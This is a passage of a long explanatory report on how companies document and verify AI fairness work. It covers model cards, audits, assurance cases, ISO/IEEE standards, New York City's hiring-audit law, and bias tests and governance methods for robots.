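| Groups | 1,000 speakers with accent A, 200 with accent B, and how the team classified them | Whether the team merged or left out a group |
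| Result | 5-point gap, 95% interval from 0.9 to 9.1, with every run listed | Whether the calculation is right and the team reported all its tests |
| Decision | Not yet passed; launch delayed | Whether the company acted on it |
| Reasons | The interval includes the limit; the team will recruit about 1,800 more speakers | Whether the explanation fits the result |
| Signatures | Researcher, approver and director | Whom to ask |
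| Review date | In six months, or at the next model update if that comes first | Whether the result is out of date |

Most of these entries take minutes if the team writes them as it works. They are much harder to reconstruct a year later, when the researcher may have left and the supplier may have withdrawn the old model.

Keeping the recordings as evidence is a problem because a voice can identify a person, and the company may have promised to delete the audio. The company could instead keep each speaker's score and a note of when it deleted the audio. Others could then repeat the calculation but not the scoring, so an independent person should score a sample of the recordings before the company deletes them.

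A record like this can be good evidence of quality, but it becomes evidence of effect only once the company adds a later result from comparable speakers, preferably with a description of what it changed in between.

### Datasheets, model cards and decision logs

Many companies already keep documents that could hold some of these entries. Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed datasheets, which record a dataset's purpose, contents, collection method and suitable uses. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards, which describe a trained model and should include its performance for different groups.

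A datasheet for the voice recordings could show that the team knew accent B was rare in its training data, but not that the team did anything about it or that the feature works badly for those speakers. The wording also matters, because "Some accents are underrepresented" is true of almost any speech dataset, whereas someone can check "40 of 10,000 speakers have accent B" and compare it with next year's figure.

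*Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) observes that, with few exceptions, the prominent frameworks for documenting data are qualitative. It proposes a "data bias profile", which measures the biases in a dataset that are associated with discrimination. Such a profile would make datasheets easier to verify. But the measurements describe only the dataset, and a product built on it may behave better or worse than they suggest.

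A model card is more direct evidence about the product because it can report error rates by group. Readers still have to trust whoever ran the test unless the card links to the results, and the figures apply only to the version tested. A supplier's card also cannot cover faults in the team's own software, such as a failure to accept a regional phrase.

A decision log is a dated list of decisions with the reasons for them and the people who made them. It is useful mainly because it can show the order of events. If the team stores the log with its code, the version history normally shows when each entry appeared and whether anybody edited it later. An outsider can then see that the team set the 3-point limit in March and tested the feature in May. If a limit first appears on the same afternoon as the result, an assessor has reason to ask why. The log cannot show what people left out of it,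 so a log with no disagreements or failed tests may be less convincing than one that records some.

### Internal audits

All these documents come from the people whose work they describe. In an internal audit, employees from outside the product team examine the documents and test the system themselves. Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020), in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, set out a procedure for doing this throughout development, with five stages. Applied to the voice-command feature, it might go like this:

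1. **Scoping.** The auditors compare the plan for the feature with the company's principles and ask whom it could harm.
2. **Mapping.** They find out who is involved, who made which decisions and who knows about the weak points.
3. **Collecting artifacts.** They gather the documents that the team should have produced, including datasheets and model cards, and note what is missing.
4. **Testing.** They run their own tests, for example with accents that the team did not consider.
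5. **Reflection.** They weigh the results against the principles, and the company decides what to fix and whether to launch.

Each stage produces documents that go into the final audit report. Testing is the stage that can turn completed forms into evidence of quality. An auditor who only collects the documents will learn only that a test report exists, much as a hospital manager looking at the computer learns only that the nurse ticked 28 boxes.

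Internal auditors can read the code, question the engineers and raise a problem before release, which outsiders can seldom do. But they work for the company that wants to launch the product, and the public may never see their report. The company can make their findings more credible by having them report to someone other than the product's director and by publishing at least the error rates.

### An assurance argument and its weak points

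An assurance case explains why the evidence supports the conclusion, which even a thorough audit file may leave the reader to work out. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) cites an international standard that defines an assurance case as a reasoned, auditable artifact supporting a claim with systematic arguments, evidence and explicit assumptions. The method is common in safety engineering. *Fair by design* (2024) applies it to AI systems that help doctors make decisions, starting with the claim that such a system is fair and supporting it with narrower claims.

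The link between a piece of evidence and a claim is called a warrant, and it is easy to leave out. In an example from *Ethical Assurance* (2021), a team claims its model is fair because they trained it under a fairness constraint, and presents the results of that process as evidence. The argument works only if the constraint was a reliable and appropriate way to make this model fair, which the team has not shown. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) calls a claim made without justification an assumption.

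Suppose the voice-command team improves its feature and tests it again. The feature now fails for 40 of 1,000 speakers with accent A (4%) and 100 of 2,000 with accent B (5%). The gap is 1 percentage point, with an interval from about −0.5 to 2.5, so the feature passes.

| Part of the argument | Content | Where it can break |
|---|---|---|
| Main claim | The feature customers use works about as well for accent B as for accent A | "About as well" means within 3 points, which may be too lenient for emergency calls |
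| Evidence | Failure rates of 4% and 5%, with the whole interval below the limit | The team ran several tests and reported the best one |
| Warrant | People who succeed with one test command will mostly succeed in daily use | Volunteers spoke close to the device; customers shout across the kitchen |
| Supporting claim | The speakers tested resemble customers with accent B | Most volunteers were students, and older people have a stronger accent |
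| Supporting claim | Customers have the version that the team tested | The supplier updated its model a week after the test |

Any one of these breaks could undermine the main claim even if every figure in the evidence row is correct. Writing the argument down helps reviewers find such breaks, even if they know little about statistics. For example, they can ask how far the volunteers stood from the device.

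The team could also ruin the argument by broadening the main claim to "the feature is fair", because the evidence covers only two accents and one kind of harm. An honest assurance case for the broader claim would need many more branches, some of which would end without evidence.

*Ethical Assurance* acknowledges that a team can also write a persuasive argument after it has already decided to launch. To guard against this, the team can draft the claims and warrants before the test, leave the evidence row empty, and ask someone who doubts the product to attack the argument. The team also needs to revise the case when new facts arrive. For example, if complaints from speakers with accent B double after launch, the fact that the product passed its test is not a reason to dismiss them.

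A company that rents a model from a supplier could ask the supplier for an assurance case and build its own on top of it. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone* proposes this modular structure for safety. The voice-command team would then at least know which of the supplier's assumptions its own case depends on.

### The ISO and IEEE standards

Standards bodies have begun to specify what companies should document. ISO's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Management system* (2023), usually known as ISO/IEC 42001, covers how an organisation should run its AI work, from policy and risk assessment to internal audit and correcting mistakes. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024) adopts the text unchanged.

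Under this standard, an organisation must keep records of its AI risk assessments, how it treats the risks, and its assessments of how each system could affect people and society. It must also keep evidence of monitoring results, internal audits, management reviews, and any failures to meet the requirements and what it did about them. These documents must be suitably identified, for example by date and author, then reviewed and approved, and changes to them must be controlled. When an organisation sets objectives for its AI work, its plans for them come close to assessable items, because they must cover what it will do, who will be responsible, when they will finish and how it will evaluate the results.

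The standard leaves the fairness content largely to the organisation. Its annex lists controls, such as setting test criteria and documenting where data came from, but an organisation may exclude a control if it justifies the exclusion in writing. The accompanying guidance lists fairness among the areas an impact assessment can include. It does not prescribe a fairness measure or set a limit for gaps between groups.

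The guidance on testing does address the voice-command team's problem by recommending documented criteria, including acceptable error rates. An organisation may also document acceptable reasons for missing a minimum performance level, such as background noise in speech recognition, an example Microsoft's 2022 Standard also used. If a system misses its criteria, the organisation should reconsider or manage the shortcomings. Designated managers must approve the plan for treating risks and accept any remaining risk. A director could therefore release the feature with a 5-point gap and still conform to the standard if the company had followed its process and kept the records.

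ISO describes the standard as a way of managing AI risks across an organisation, rather than examining the details of specific applications. Conformity is good evidence that a company has a working system for assigning and reviewing tasks, but a customer who wants to know whether a product works for people with a particular accent should still ask for the test results.

According to the IEEE working group, IEEE 7003-2024, a standard on algorithmic bias, centres on a "bias profile", a document in which a team records how it has considered bias over the system's life. The standard also includes criteria for choosing the datasets used to check a system for bias, and guidelines for setting and communicating the limits within which a system has been validated (IEEE, 2025). It also suggests ways to keep users from misreading outputs, for example by mistaking correlation for cause.

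The attention to limits is useful. If the voice-command team has tested only adults, it should record this so that nobody uses the result to justify putting the feature in a toy. But IEEE's summary describes processes and methods, and includes no maximum gap that a product must stay within. A completed bias profile would therefore be evidence that a team had considered bias and, depending on its contents, might also be evidence of quality.

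A newer standard, IEEE 3198, specifies fairness metrics, how to calculate them, and the conditions and procedures for tests (IEEE, 2025). A team could use IEEE 7003 to decide what to examine and IEEE 3198 to calculate the result consistently, but someone would still have to decide how large a gap is acceptable.

### New York City's hiring law

Companies can choose whether to follow these standards, but New York City's Local Law 144 has required annual independent bias audits of certain automated hiring and promotion tools since July 2023. Employers that use these tools must also publish a summary of the audit results and notify candidates.

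The law also specifies the measure. The auditor calculates an impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by that of the most frequently selected group, for categories of sex, race or ethnicity, and combinations of these. In US employment practice, a ratio below 0.8 is a common warning sign under what is known as the four-fifths rule. The invented hiring tool's ratio of 0.67 for women would fall below that threshold.

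On paper, this duty is much more definite than anything in the Microsoft checklist. It has a task, an owner, an outside examiner and public evidence, but no pass criterion. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) notes that employers have no obligations under this law when an audit finds a disparity. An employer could publish the ratio of 0.67 and keep using the tool, although other anti-discrimination laws would still apply.

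Few employers visibly complied. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers as if they were looking for jobs. They found audit reports from 18 employers (5%) and notices to candidates from 13 (3%).

The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law by not posting an audit. Some may not have used a hiring tool at all. Others may have decided that theirs was exempt, because the law applies only if a tool's output is the sole factor in a decision, outweighs every other factor or overrules other conclusions, including those of people. Two employers could use the same software and have different duties, depending on how much weight they said they gave its scores. An employer might also have completed an audit and kept it private, or posted it where the students didn't find it. *Null Compliance* is named for this situation, in which outsiders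 cannot tell a violation from an exemption.

The reports that did appear are hard to interpret for the same reason. Nearly all of them showed impact ratios above 0.8, which could mean that the tools were mostly acceptable by that standard or that employers with worse results didn't publish them. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, while publishing a bad ratio could help someone bring a far more expensive discrimination case. Companies may also be tempted to keep bad results out of their internal records, since a written note that a product failed its fairness test could be used in court. Lawyers may therefore prefer vaguer records, which are less useful to the approver.

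The audits varied in what they could prove. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the rules leave open whether an auditor examines the tool alone or the whole hiring decision, how the auditor gets access to the algorithm, and how to interpret the evidence. Most employers rent their tools, and *Null Compliance* reports that neither they nor their auditors typically have access to the training data and inner workings of the supplier's tool. More reports appeared over time, but by early November 2024, 16 months after the law took effect, Gerchick et al. (2025) could find only 44.

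A later state audit found that the city had not been checking compliance well. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a law firm's account, reports that the New York State Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" in December 2025 and criticised the handling of complaints and the accuracy of compliance reviews. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, report that the city had found little non-compliance among 32 companies, whereas the state's auditors found 17 potential violations. The city has agreed to adopt most of the recommendations.

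The law produced some public information that would not otherwise exist and created work for independent auditors, but there is no good evidence of its effect on hiring. *Null Compliance* concludes that researchers cannot know whether the law has reduced discrimination, increased it or made it harder to monitor. A register of every covered tool, including those that employers consider exempt, with their reasons, would have made the missing audits much easier to interpret. A company could do the same with its checklist by listing every product and requiring a reason for any that has no fairness record.

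### Records that software writes

Software can take over some of this work. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, describe a tool that their company, Eticas, built to automate the tests in Local Law 144. An impact ratio is easy to calculate, but they discuss harder problems, including which data an audit needs, which groups it includes and how reliable the data is. If many applicants don't state their race, the software can still produce a ratio that looks complete but covers only those who did. Eticas sells auditing, so it has an interest in automation, which makes its frankness about these problems more useful.

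*Pramana* (2026) proposes collecting evidence while a system runs. At present, an auditor may have to reconstruct from old logs how a hiring system scored each candidate. Under the proposal, the system would record each claim it made about a candidate and the source it checked the claim against. A rejected applicant could then find out, for example, that the system had misread a two-year gap in their CV. Such a record would be stronger evidence than a report assembled months later, but it wouldn't show that the decision was fair. The system could accurately record its use of an unfair rule, such as rejecting everyone with a two-year gap.

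Language models raise a different problem because they can also write the explanations. A detailed model card used to be weak evidence of effort, since somebody had to spend hours on it and probably learned something about the model by doing so. A language model can now draft one from a project's files in minutes, including a thoughtful paragraph on the limits of the test data. That paragraph may be correct, and it may alert the team to something it had missed. But good writing is no longer evidence that anyone on the team thought about the problem, or even read the document.

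Reviewers should give more weight to evidence that a text generator cannot supply from the project's files, such as recordings from real speakers, written replies from the people consulted and the raw output of the test. Software can help check this evidence by comparing the figures in a model card with the test output, confirming that the released version is the one the team tested, and flagging a limit that changed after the result came in. These checks only compare records, so they will not reveal that the team recruited the wrong speakers or forgot a group.

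The approver can get some of the missing evidence from a short conversation with the product manager, by asking why the limit is 3 points, which result was most worrying and what the team changed because of it. Someone who took part in the work should be able to answer without opening the document. The approver can also choose a few records each quarter and have somebody rerun the tests. This takes far more work than reading a summary but would show whether the records can be trusted.

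## Fairness checks in robotics teams

People choose to use a voice-command feature, and when it gets a command wrong, they can usually try again. A delivery robot on a sidewalk moves among people who never bought it or agreed to its terms, and it can knock over someone it fails to detect.

Hundt, Schuller and Kacianka (2024), in *Towards Equitable Agile Research and Development of AI and Robotics*, give the hypothetical example of a sidewalk robot that fails to stop for someone travelling backwards in a wheelchair. Some wheelchair users routinely travel this way, pushing themselves with their feet. But software trained mostly on people who face the way they are going may predict that this person will move away from the robot. The robot's average stopping rate would hardly reflect the problem, because few of the people it meets travel backwards.

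Hundt and colleagues want a team to have a process for changing the design when a case like this turns up, and don't expect it to foresee every one. Changing the design is harder with a robot than with an app. The company may be able to fix a fault in the prediction software with an update that week, but if the sensor sits too high to detect the back of a low chair, someone has to design, build and test a new mount and fit it to every robot. Teams can learn a lot beforehand from simulations, mock-ups and off-the-shelf parts, so a fairness item is most useful before the company orders the final hardware.

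### Where a robot's bias comes from

*Fairness and Bias in Robot Learning* (Londoño, Hurtado and colleagues, 2022) surveys research on robots that learn from data, demonstrations or trial and error. It finds that fairness work in this field is at an early stage, well behind similar work on language software. It sorts the sources of bias into four levels, and a team building sidewalk robots could check for bias at each one.

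| Level | How bias gets in | Example for the sidewalk robot (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Data | The training data leaves out some people or repeats old prejudices | Few recordings include wheelchair users |
| Model | The software links a personal characteristic to an action | It treats slow walkers as obstacles to overtake |
| Implementation | Real streets differ from the test site, or the robot keeps adapting to the people it meets most | It works well on a campus where most people are young |
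| Social conditions | The robot operates in a society that is already unequal | The company serves only wealthy districts |

One of the survey's examples is a simulated rescue robot that used census data to decide where to search after an earthquake. Age and ethnicity vary from district to district, so its routes favoured some groups over others. Leaving such characteristics out of the data may not help, because a robot that learns to navigate by copying people can pick up differences in how they treat men and women even if the data has no gender labels.

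Treating everyone identically isn't always the right goal either. Londoño and colleagues describe a navigation program that kept robots further away from women than from men, and they see no justification for it. But they accept different treatment when there is a good reason, such as recognising a disability to meet that person's needs. If a sidewalk robot gave wheelchair users more room, a disaggregated evaluation would show a gap between groups, even though the extra room is an improvement. The pass criterion therefore has to describe the harm, such as a collision or a blocked path, instead of requiring equal distances.

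### A robot arm that sorted people by appearance

The best-known experiment on stereotyping by robots took place entirely in simulation. In *Robots Enact Malignant Stereotypes*, Hundt, Agnew and colleagues (2022) tested a published program for controlling a robot arm. The program relied on CLIP, an OpenAI model trained on captioned images from the internet to match pictures to text.

In each trial, the simulated arm had two blocks and an empty brown box in front of it. Each block had one person's passport-style photo on every side. The program received a command such as "pack the doctor block in the brown box" and could take up to three actions. The photos came from a research database of 597 people who had stated their own sex and race or ethnicity. The researchers used 62 commands and ran 1.3 million trials.

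The robot arm put blocks with men's faces in the box about 49% of the time and blocks with women's faces about 42% of the time. The widest gap, nearly 12 percentage points, was between Asian men and Black women. Some commands also led to stereotyped choices. The arm picked Black men about 10% more often for "criminal" than for "person", and Latino men about 10% more often for "janitor". It was less likely to pick women of any group for "doctor", and more likely to pick Black and Latina women for "homemaker".

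Hundt, Agnew and colleagues counted any statistically significant difference between groups as discriminatory, and found such differences in 27 of 28 comparisons. With 1.3 million trials, this criterion is very strict, and even a gap of about half a point between Latino and Asian men was significant. The voice-command team had the opposite problem because its 200 speakers were too few to show whether a 5-point gap was real. A robotics team that can run very large numbers of simulations should therefore decide in advance how large a gap matters, so that it doesn't spend its time on differences nobody would notice.

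A more basic problem is that the robot acted on these commands at all. A photo doesn't show whether someone is a doctor or a criminal, so the right response was to do nothing. If the pass criterion had been equal selection rates, a robot that picked out "criminals" equally often from every group would have passed, even though it would still have been unacceptable.

The researchers therefore also measured how often the arm did nothing for a whole trial, which was 33% of the time. They point out that a robot with its emergency stop pressed would have scored 100%. They knew of no existing method that would let a robot recognise and refuse an improper command, so the arm probably did nothing mostly for other reasons.

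The experiment covered one program and used blocks with photos on them, which running a warehouse does not require. The database included only two sexes and a few broad American categories of race and ethnicity. Hundt, Agnew and colleagues argue that a system that fails in simulation should not proceed to physical tests, but that passing would not show it was ready for release. This is a sensible rule for a robotics team because a failure in simulation costs little and hurts nobody.

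### Robots that run on language models

Newer robots often use a language model to interpret requests and plan actions. Azeem, Hundt and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions*, tested two such models, GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B, without a physical robot. Their prompts described a person and a task, such as guarding a building, rescuing people or choosing how close to stand to someone. They calculated how likely the model was to choose each option, such as low, medium or high risk.

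Mistral rated people described as Palestinian, Muslim or Middle Eastern as high security risks, with a probability of at least 0.7. GPT-3.5 assigned low trust to blind and paralysed people in a manufacturing task. It also predicted that someone described as a "gypsy", a word many Romani people consider a slur, would have a dirty room, but did not predict this for someone described as Romani. A team that tested only with polite terms would have missed this bias.

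Some of the gaps favoured disadvantaged groups. In the rescue task, GPT-3.5 gave low priority to people described as white or able-bodied. Its predictions also depended on combinations of traits. It predicted a dirty room for a white man with ADHD but not for a Black man with ADHD. A team that checked race and disability separately could not have predicted that result.

Both models are long out of date, so their scores are weak evidence about a robot built in late 2026, but the problem persists. *Fairness risk and its privacy-enabled solution in AI-driven robotic applications* (2026) reports bias in a navigation task where a model that handles both images and text chose a path for a person. The request included personal details such as "Tom, 25 years old, Asian". A sidewalk robot team could remove much of this risk by giving the model such details only when the task needs them. It would still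 have to test what the model infers from camera images.

### A method for the whole project

Hundt, Schuller and Kacianka wanted to help teams use lists like the Microsoft checklist. Their method adds fairness steps to Scrum's sprints and meetings. It divides a project into five phases, numbered 0 to 4, followed by a planned wind-down. At each transition, the team answers gating questions. Depending on the answers, the team may go back to rework the design or end the project. The questions in the table come from a 2023 draft by Hundt and colleagues, and the last column applies them to the sidewalk robot.

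| Phase | Gating questions, shortened | What the sidewalk team might ask |
|---|---|---|
| 0. Identify the project | Is a technical solution appropriate? Is there a simpler approach? | Could couriers on cargo bikes do this? |
| 1. Design, develop and test in sprints | Is it easy to use and override? Is it safe for minoritised groups? | Can a blind pedestrian make it move aside? |
| 2. Run a limited pilot | Will people use it? What are the negatives and positives? | Do people cross the road to avoid it? |
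| 3. Run a controlled trial | Does the evidence show that it solves the problem within equity and environmental limits? | Does it stop for wheelchair users as reliably as for people on foot? |
| 4. Deploy and keep assessing | Is it still safe, equitable and accurate, and for whom? | Have complaints risen since the last update? |

The phase 0 questions can save a company years of work. Hundt and colleagues cite a study which found that robots in Japanese elder care created more work for staff, who had to set up, move, clean and supervise them. One robot was supposed to lead exercises that staff had previously led, but residents joined in only if a staff member stood there copying it.

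A team starts its wind-down plan in phase 0 and updates it as the project continues. Hundt and colleagues recommend that a team that stops early publish its reasons. They cite a project on emotion recognition for autistic adults, which its researchers ended after negative feedback from participants. A wind-down plan makes it easier to treat stopping as a normal outcome and lets the company decide early what would happen to its staff, its customers and 200 robots it no longer needed.

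Between the gates, the method adds questions to two regular meetings, sprint planning and the retrospective. The team asks how its last and next tasks affect different groups, paying particular attention to people who belong to several minoritised groups at once. It also asks what it has missed, what its members have learned, and whether it needs to act on its scorecards, audits or fairness checklists. The team listens to people at the meeting who identify themselves as belonging to an affected group.

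If the team concludes that a task won't affect some group, it must assume that it has overlooked something and prioritise investigating this in the next sprint. This is a clever way to discourage box-ticking, because "no impact" is normally the easiest answer to give. But the rule could quickly become unworkable. A team that fixes a battery charger would have to investigate the effects on every group it had listed, and after a few sprints people would probably start writing "minor impact" instead. The rule would work better if the team applied it only to changes in how the robot senses people, moves or communicates.

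Hundt and colleagues also suggest that team members spend time learning about affected groups, for example two hours a week, and use the daily meeting to share something they have learned. Managers would have to count this as work.

### A committee that can stop the project

The most radical part of the method is its governing committee. Half of its members plus one are participants, meaning potential users and other people whom the project may affect. The rest are managers, researchers, developers and others with a traditional role in the project. The committee might meet once per sprint, and it can set the project's direction or halt the project. Hundt and colleagues offer these voting thresholds only as examples.

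| Decision | Share of votes needed | Votes on a committee of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Pause all or part of the project | More than 33%, or one person where safety is critical | 4, or 1 |
| Make a major ethical decision | More than 50% | 7 |
| Stop | More than 50% | 7 |
| Wind down | More than 66% | 8 |

A committee of 12 would have seven participants and five insiders. If everyone voted, the participants could stop the project without any insider's support, but they would need one insider's vote to wind it down. The insiders could pause the project on their own but not stop it. If the sidewalk robot failed to stop for a wheelchair user, any one member could call a pause.

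This goes well beyond the consultations that most companies hold, and it comes closer than the other methods to getting bystanders' consent. But seven people cannot represent everyone who uses the sidewalk, and Hundt and colleagues acknowledge that different groups may have conflicting needs. For example, a loud warning sound could help blind pedestrians but distress some autistic people. Participants would also depend on the team for test results, so they need access to the raw data and perhaps their own adviser.

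A team can pause only part of a product. Hundt and colleagues suggest that if a car's automated steering proved reliable on highways but not in residential areas, the company could restrict it to highways. Similarly, the sidewalk team might keep its robots off narrow pavements. The method also calls for overrides on the machine itself, like the red stop button on many industrial robots. On a street, though, teenagers could misuse a button placed within a wheelchair user's reach.

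Hundt and colleagues acknowledge that executives could overrule the whole process. Someone who wants to launch could ignore the committee, and people who raise problems may be forced out of the organisation. The voting rules would be much stronger if the company wrote them into a contract with the participants or into the terms of its funding, so that overruling a vote had consequences.

### Records, scorecards and the four-part test

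The method requires a team to log the checklist steps it has followed, its ethical decisions and the reasons for them. The log also records feedback on fairness, what the team changed in response, and why it made or rejected each change. It includes decisions not to go ahead. A very small team can keep the log in a text file.

Scorecards add the views of participants and staff. Hundt and colleagues adapted them from cards for patient-led medical research. The five cards cover the burden a project places on participants, how the project is governed, how ready the organisation is, how far participants shape the research, and how well researchers and staff are supported. Each item is scored from −2 to 2, with a description of every score, as in this shortened example on pay.

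| Score | Level of collaboration | Pay for participants |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | None | Below the market rate, with nothing for expenses, harm or risk |
| −1 | Minimal | The market rate, with nothing for expenses, harm or risk |
| 0 | Acceptable | The market rate, plus expected expenses, harm and risk |
| 1 | Great | At least the market rate, with improvements for everyone when someone asks for a change |
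| 2 | Ideal | At least the market rate, with participants helping to decide what they receive |

Even one score of −2 should lead to some action. Hundt and colleagues guess that most current AI and robotics projects would get at least one. A large difference between developers' and participants' scores is also a warning. People can submit an extra card anonymously at any time, although in a small project others may be able to guess who wrote it.

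These descriptions are much more useful than a bare question such as "Do you treat participants fairly?", because an outsider can check what the company paid. But the scorecards cover the project's relationship with its participants, so a company could score 2 on every item and still build a robot that hits wheelchairs.

The next table applies the test of task, owner, pass criterion and evidence to the main steps.

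| Step | Task | Owner | Pass criterion | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gating questions | Stated | None named | None, the team judges its own answers | Decision log |
| Questions at planning and retrospective meetings | Stated | The team as a whole | Partial: "it won't" leads to a new task | The new task and the log |
| Decision log | Stated | None named | A list of what to record | The log itself |
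| Scorecards | Stated | None named | Partial: 0 is acceptable and −2 calls for action | Completed cards |
| Votes to pause, stop or wind down | Stated | The committee | A share of the votes | Recorded result |

The votes come closest to being assessable because they have a numerical threshold and a committee with the authority to act, both of which the Microsoft checklist lacks. But the threshold determines only whether the committee has made a decision, and members can vote to continue for bad reasons. Most of the other steps leave good records but need a named owner and a clearer standard.

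The larger weakness is that Hundt and colleagues report no trial of the method, only feedback from experts in universities and industry. Several parts of it have been used elsewhere, including Scrum, the patient scorecards and the factory rule that any worker may stop the line. It is unclear whether a robotics team could use them all together and still complete its robot.

### Turning the wheelchair case into an item

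A sidewalk team could fill some of these gaps itself. Suppose it writes the following item for the gate between the pilot and the controlled trial:

*The test lead runs 300 encounters with people who use wheelchairs, half of them travelling backwards, on dry and wet pavements. The robot must stop at least one metre away every time. A safety reviewer outside the team watches a sample of the runs and approves the result.*

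This invented checklist item has a task, an owner, an approver and a pass criterion, and the team could keep video and sensor data as evidence. It does not allow even a small gap between groups, because a collision can injure someone.

But a perfect result doesn't prove that the robot is safe. If the robot's true failure rate were 1%, it would get through 300 independent runs without a failure about 5% of the time. Only 150 of the runs involve people travelling backwards, so a 2% failure rate for them would go unnoticed about as often. At that rate, a fleet that met 1,000 such people in a year could fail to stop for 20 of them.

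The team would need about 3,000 clean runs with people travelling backwards to rule out a failure rate of 0.1% with the same confidence. It cannot reasonably ask volunteers to roll towards a moving robot that many times. It could do most runs in simulation or with an empty chair on a motorised base, and use fewer supervised runs with people to check that the simulation is realistic. Wheelchair users should help design those runs, since engineers may not know how people steer backwards on a slope or what they do when something blocks a dropped kerb.

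### A checklist for robots in public places

*A Checklist for Deploying Robots in Public* (Liang, Babel and colleagues, 2026) offers more practical help with such tests. Researchers who study robots in places such as museums and stations often learn from mistakes they never publish, so other groups repeat them. Liang and colleagues had 42 years of combined experience with such work in Europe and North America. They pooled lists of the steps they had taken or wished they had taken, then sorted them by phase (before, during and after a study) and by subject (the robot, the people and the public site).

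The resulting checklist is a set of 48 topic cards on a website, each with more detailed items on the back. Users can select and edit cards and download their own version. Liang and colleagues then interviewed six researchers for an hour each while they explored the checklist. All six found it potentially useful, and one said, "I would have needed this checklist 2 years ago!" Their comments led to new cards and items. One researcher objected that some projects choose the site before the robot, so Liang and colleagues made the order of the cards more flexible.

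The only complete deployment described is by Sydney Thompson, one of the researchers behind the checklist, who used it for a robot study in a university rotunda. The cards helped Thompson anticipate questions from the building's administrators and write troubleshooting guides for the people handling the robot. They also reminded the handlers to note unusual behaviour, such as people lingering inside on a rainy day. The checklist did not prevent every problem. More people came than expected, the robot moved more than it had in tests, and a motor overheated. In another example, an interviewee adapted cards to an eye-tracking study, but did so during the interview.

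This is useful evidence that the list can help with planning, but it comes from one deployment by someone who helped write the list, with no comparison to a similar study that didn't use it. The list is also meant for researchers rather than product teams, and it covers much more than fairness, including Wi-Fi, battery life, thank-you notes and the emotional strain of fieldwork.

Several cards are relevant to fairness. They cover whether people can adjust the robot's volume and read its display in bright light, whether it blocks an emergency exit, and how passers-by can have their data removed. Many items, such as visiting the site at the time of day when the robot will be there, are concrete enough for an outsider to check.

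A sensible engineering check can miss a fairness problem. For one checklist item, researchers visit a site and look for surfaces that could be difficult for the robot, including tactile paving, the raised strips that guide blind pedestrians. A team could complete this item by choosing a robot with bigger wheels, but still park it on the strips, in blind pedestrians' way. The team should also ask who relies on each surface and require the robot to keep it clear.

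### BS 8611 and ethical hazards

Robot makers already assess physical risks, and the British standard BS 8611 extends this approach to ethical risks. Its first edition, BSI's *Robots and robotic devices* (2016), gives guidance on identifying ethical harm and designing robots to avoid it. It lists 20 ethical hazards in four groups: societal, application, commercial and financial, and environmental. A new edition replaced it in March 2023.

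*Ethical Risk Assessment for Social Robots* describes the three usual stages of a risk assessment, in which a team identifies what could cause harm, judges how serious and acceptable each risk is, and decides how to reduce it. For the sidewalk robot, one hazard might be blocking a dropped kerb. The team would judge how often this could happen and how it would affect someone who cannot step off the pavement, then program the robot never to wait there. Stahl writes in *Pflegeroboter* that the standard also reminds designers to review hazards with the people and animals they may affect.

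This process is familiar to engineers and can produce a clear task and a written record. But BS 8611 is guidance, and companies cannot claim to comply with the 2016 edition, according to the trade press article *BS 8611:2016, ethical design and application of robots*. A customer therefore cannot ask for a certificate and has to read the risk assessment instead. A company could make that easier by publishing which hazards it found, whom it consulted and which risks it accepted.

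Published examples show that people can use this kind of assessment, but not how well it works. In *RoboTed*, Winfield and Winkle (2020) assessed an imaginary smart teddy bear and reported that considering ethical risks can prompt design changes, though changing an imaginary product requires no real work. *Ethical assessment of a hospital disinfection robot*, by McGinn, Scott and colleagues, describes a more realistic case, the introduction of a robot in the radiology department of a European hospital. They combined the method in BS 8611 with an ethics canvas, a worksheet for thinking through a project's effects. The canvas alone produced 49 distinct points, which need ranking, as Spotify's list of biases does.

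*EHAZOP* (2024) describes another method of ethical hazard analysis and applies it to Ari, an assistive robot. It presents the results as a proof of concept, so they are evidence that the method can identify concerns, but not that using it made a robot fairer.

Most of this work comes from researchers, and it contains very little about commercial robotics teams. It doesn't establish how often such teams use fairness checks, who approves the results or whether a failed check delays a launch. Companies with robots on the street could provide much better evidence, since they can count emergency stops, collisions and complaints. But to compare these figures between groups, a company would have to record which passers-by used a wheelchair or a white cane, and those people have not agreed to that. Companies could get some of the same information without classifying everyone who passes if they invited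 disabled people to paid trials and made it easy for anyone to report a problem.

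## What happens when teams are given checklists

Software teams have been studied much more extensively than robotics companies. The 2026 review by Deng and colleagues gives the broadest picture of what has changed since the first fairness checklists appeared. It covers checklists alongside training, documentation, software tools and other kinds of responsible AI work.

### What has improved and what hasn't

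In studies from 2019 to 2022, many developers had never thought that fairness was relevant to their work until a researcher asked about it, and some believed that their products raised no fairness issues. Participants in more recent studies generally know about the subject and can explain why it matters. Most of these comparisons involve different people at different companies, so part of the change may come from who took part. Vaast, whose work the review includes, avoided this problem by interviewing the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023. Those practitioners also described a shift towards taking AI ethics seriously.

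The review describes specialist jobs and formal procedures, and some developers now also test for fairness out of habit. In early studies, researchers often had to introduce participants to fairness tools they had never heard of, but many participants in recent studies already used one and had adapted it to their work.

More than 120 of the 161 papers report that people lack the expertise or training for this work, including people whose job it is. In several interview studies between 2021 and 2025, practitioners wanted to use fairness software but couldn't tell disparate impact, a gap in selection rates, from equal opportunity. A team that confuses the two may test for the wrong harm, since the invented hiring tool did badly on disparate impact but well on equal opportunity.

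More than 120 papers mention that companies give this work lower priority than other AI development. Specialists often have to fit their tests into the product team's schedule, which may leave time for only a superficial check. More than 100 papers report that guidelines, tools and policies are too abstract for real projects. Bughin's 2024 survey of more than 1,000 senior executives in the US and Europe found the same difficulty, largely because published guidelines don't correspond to particular stages of development.

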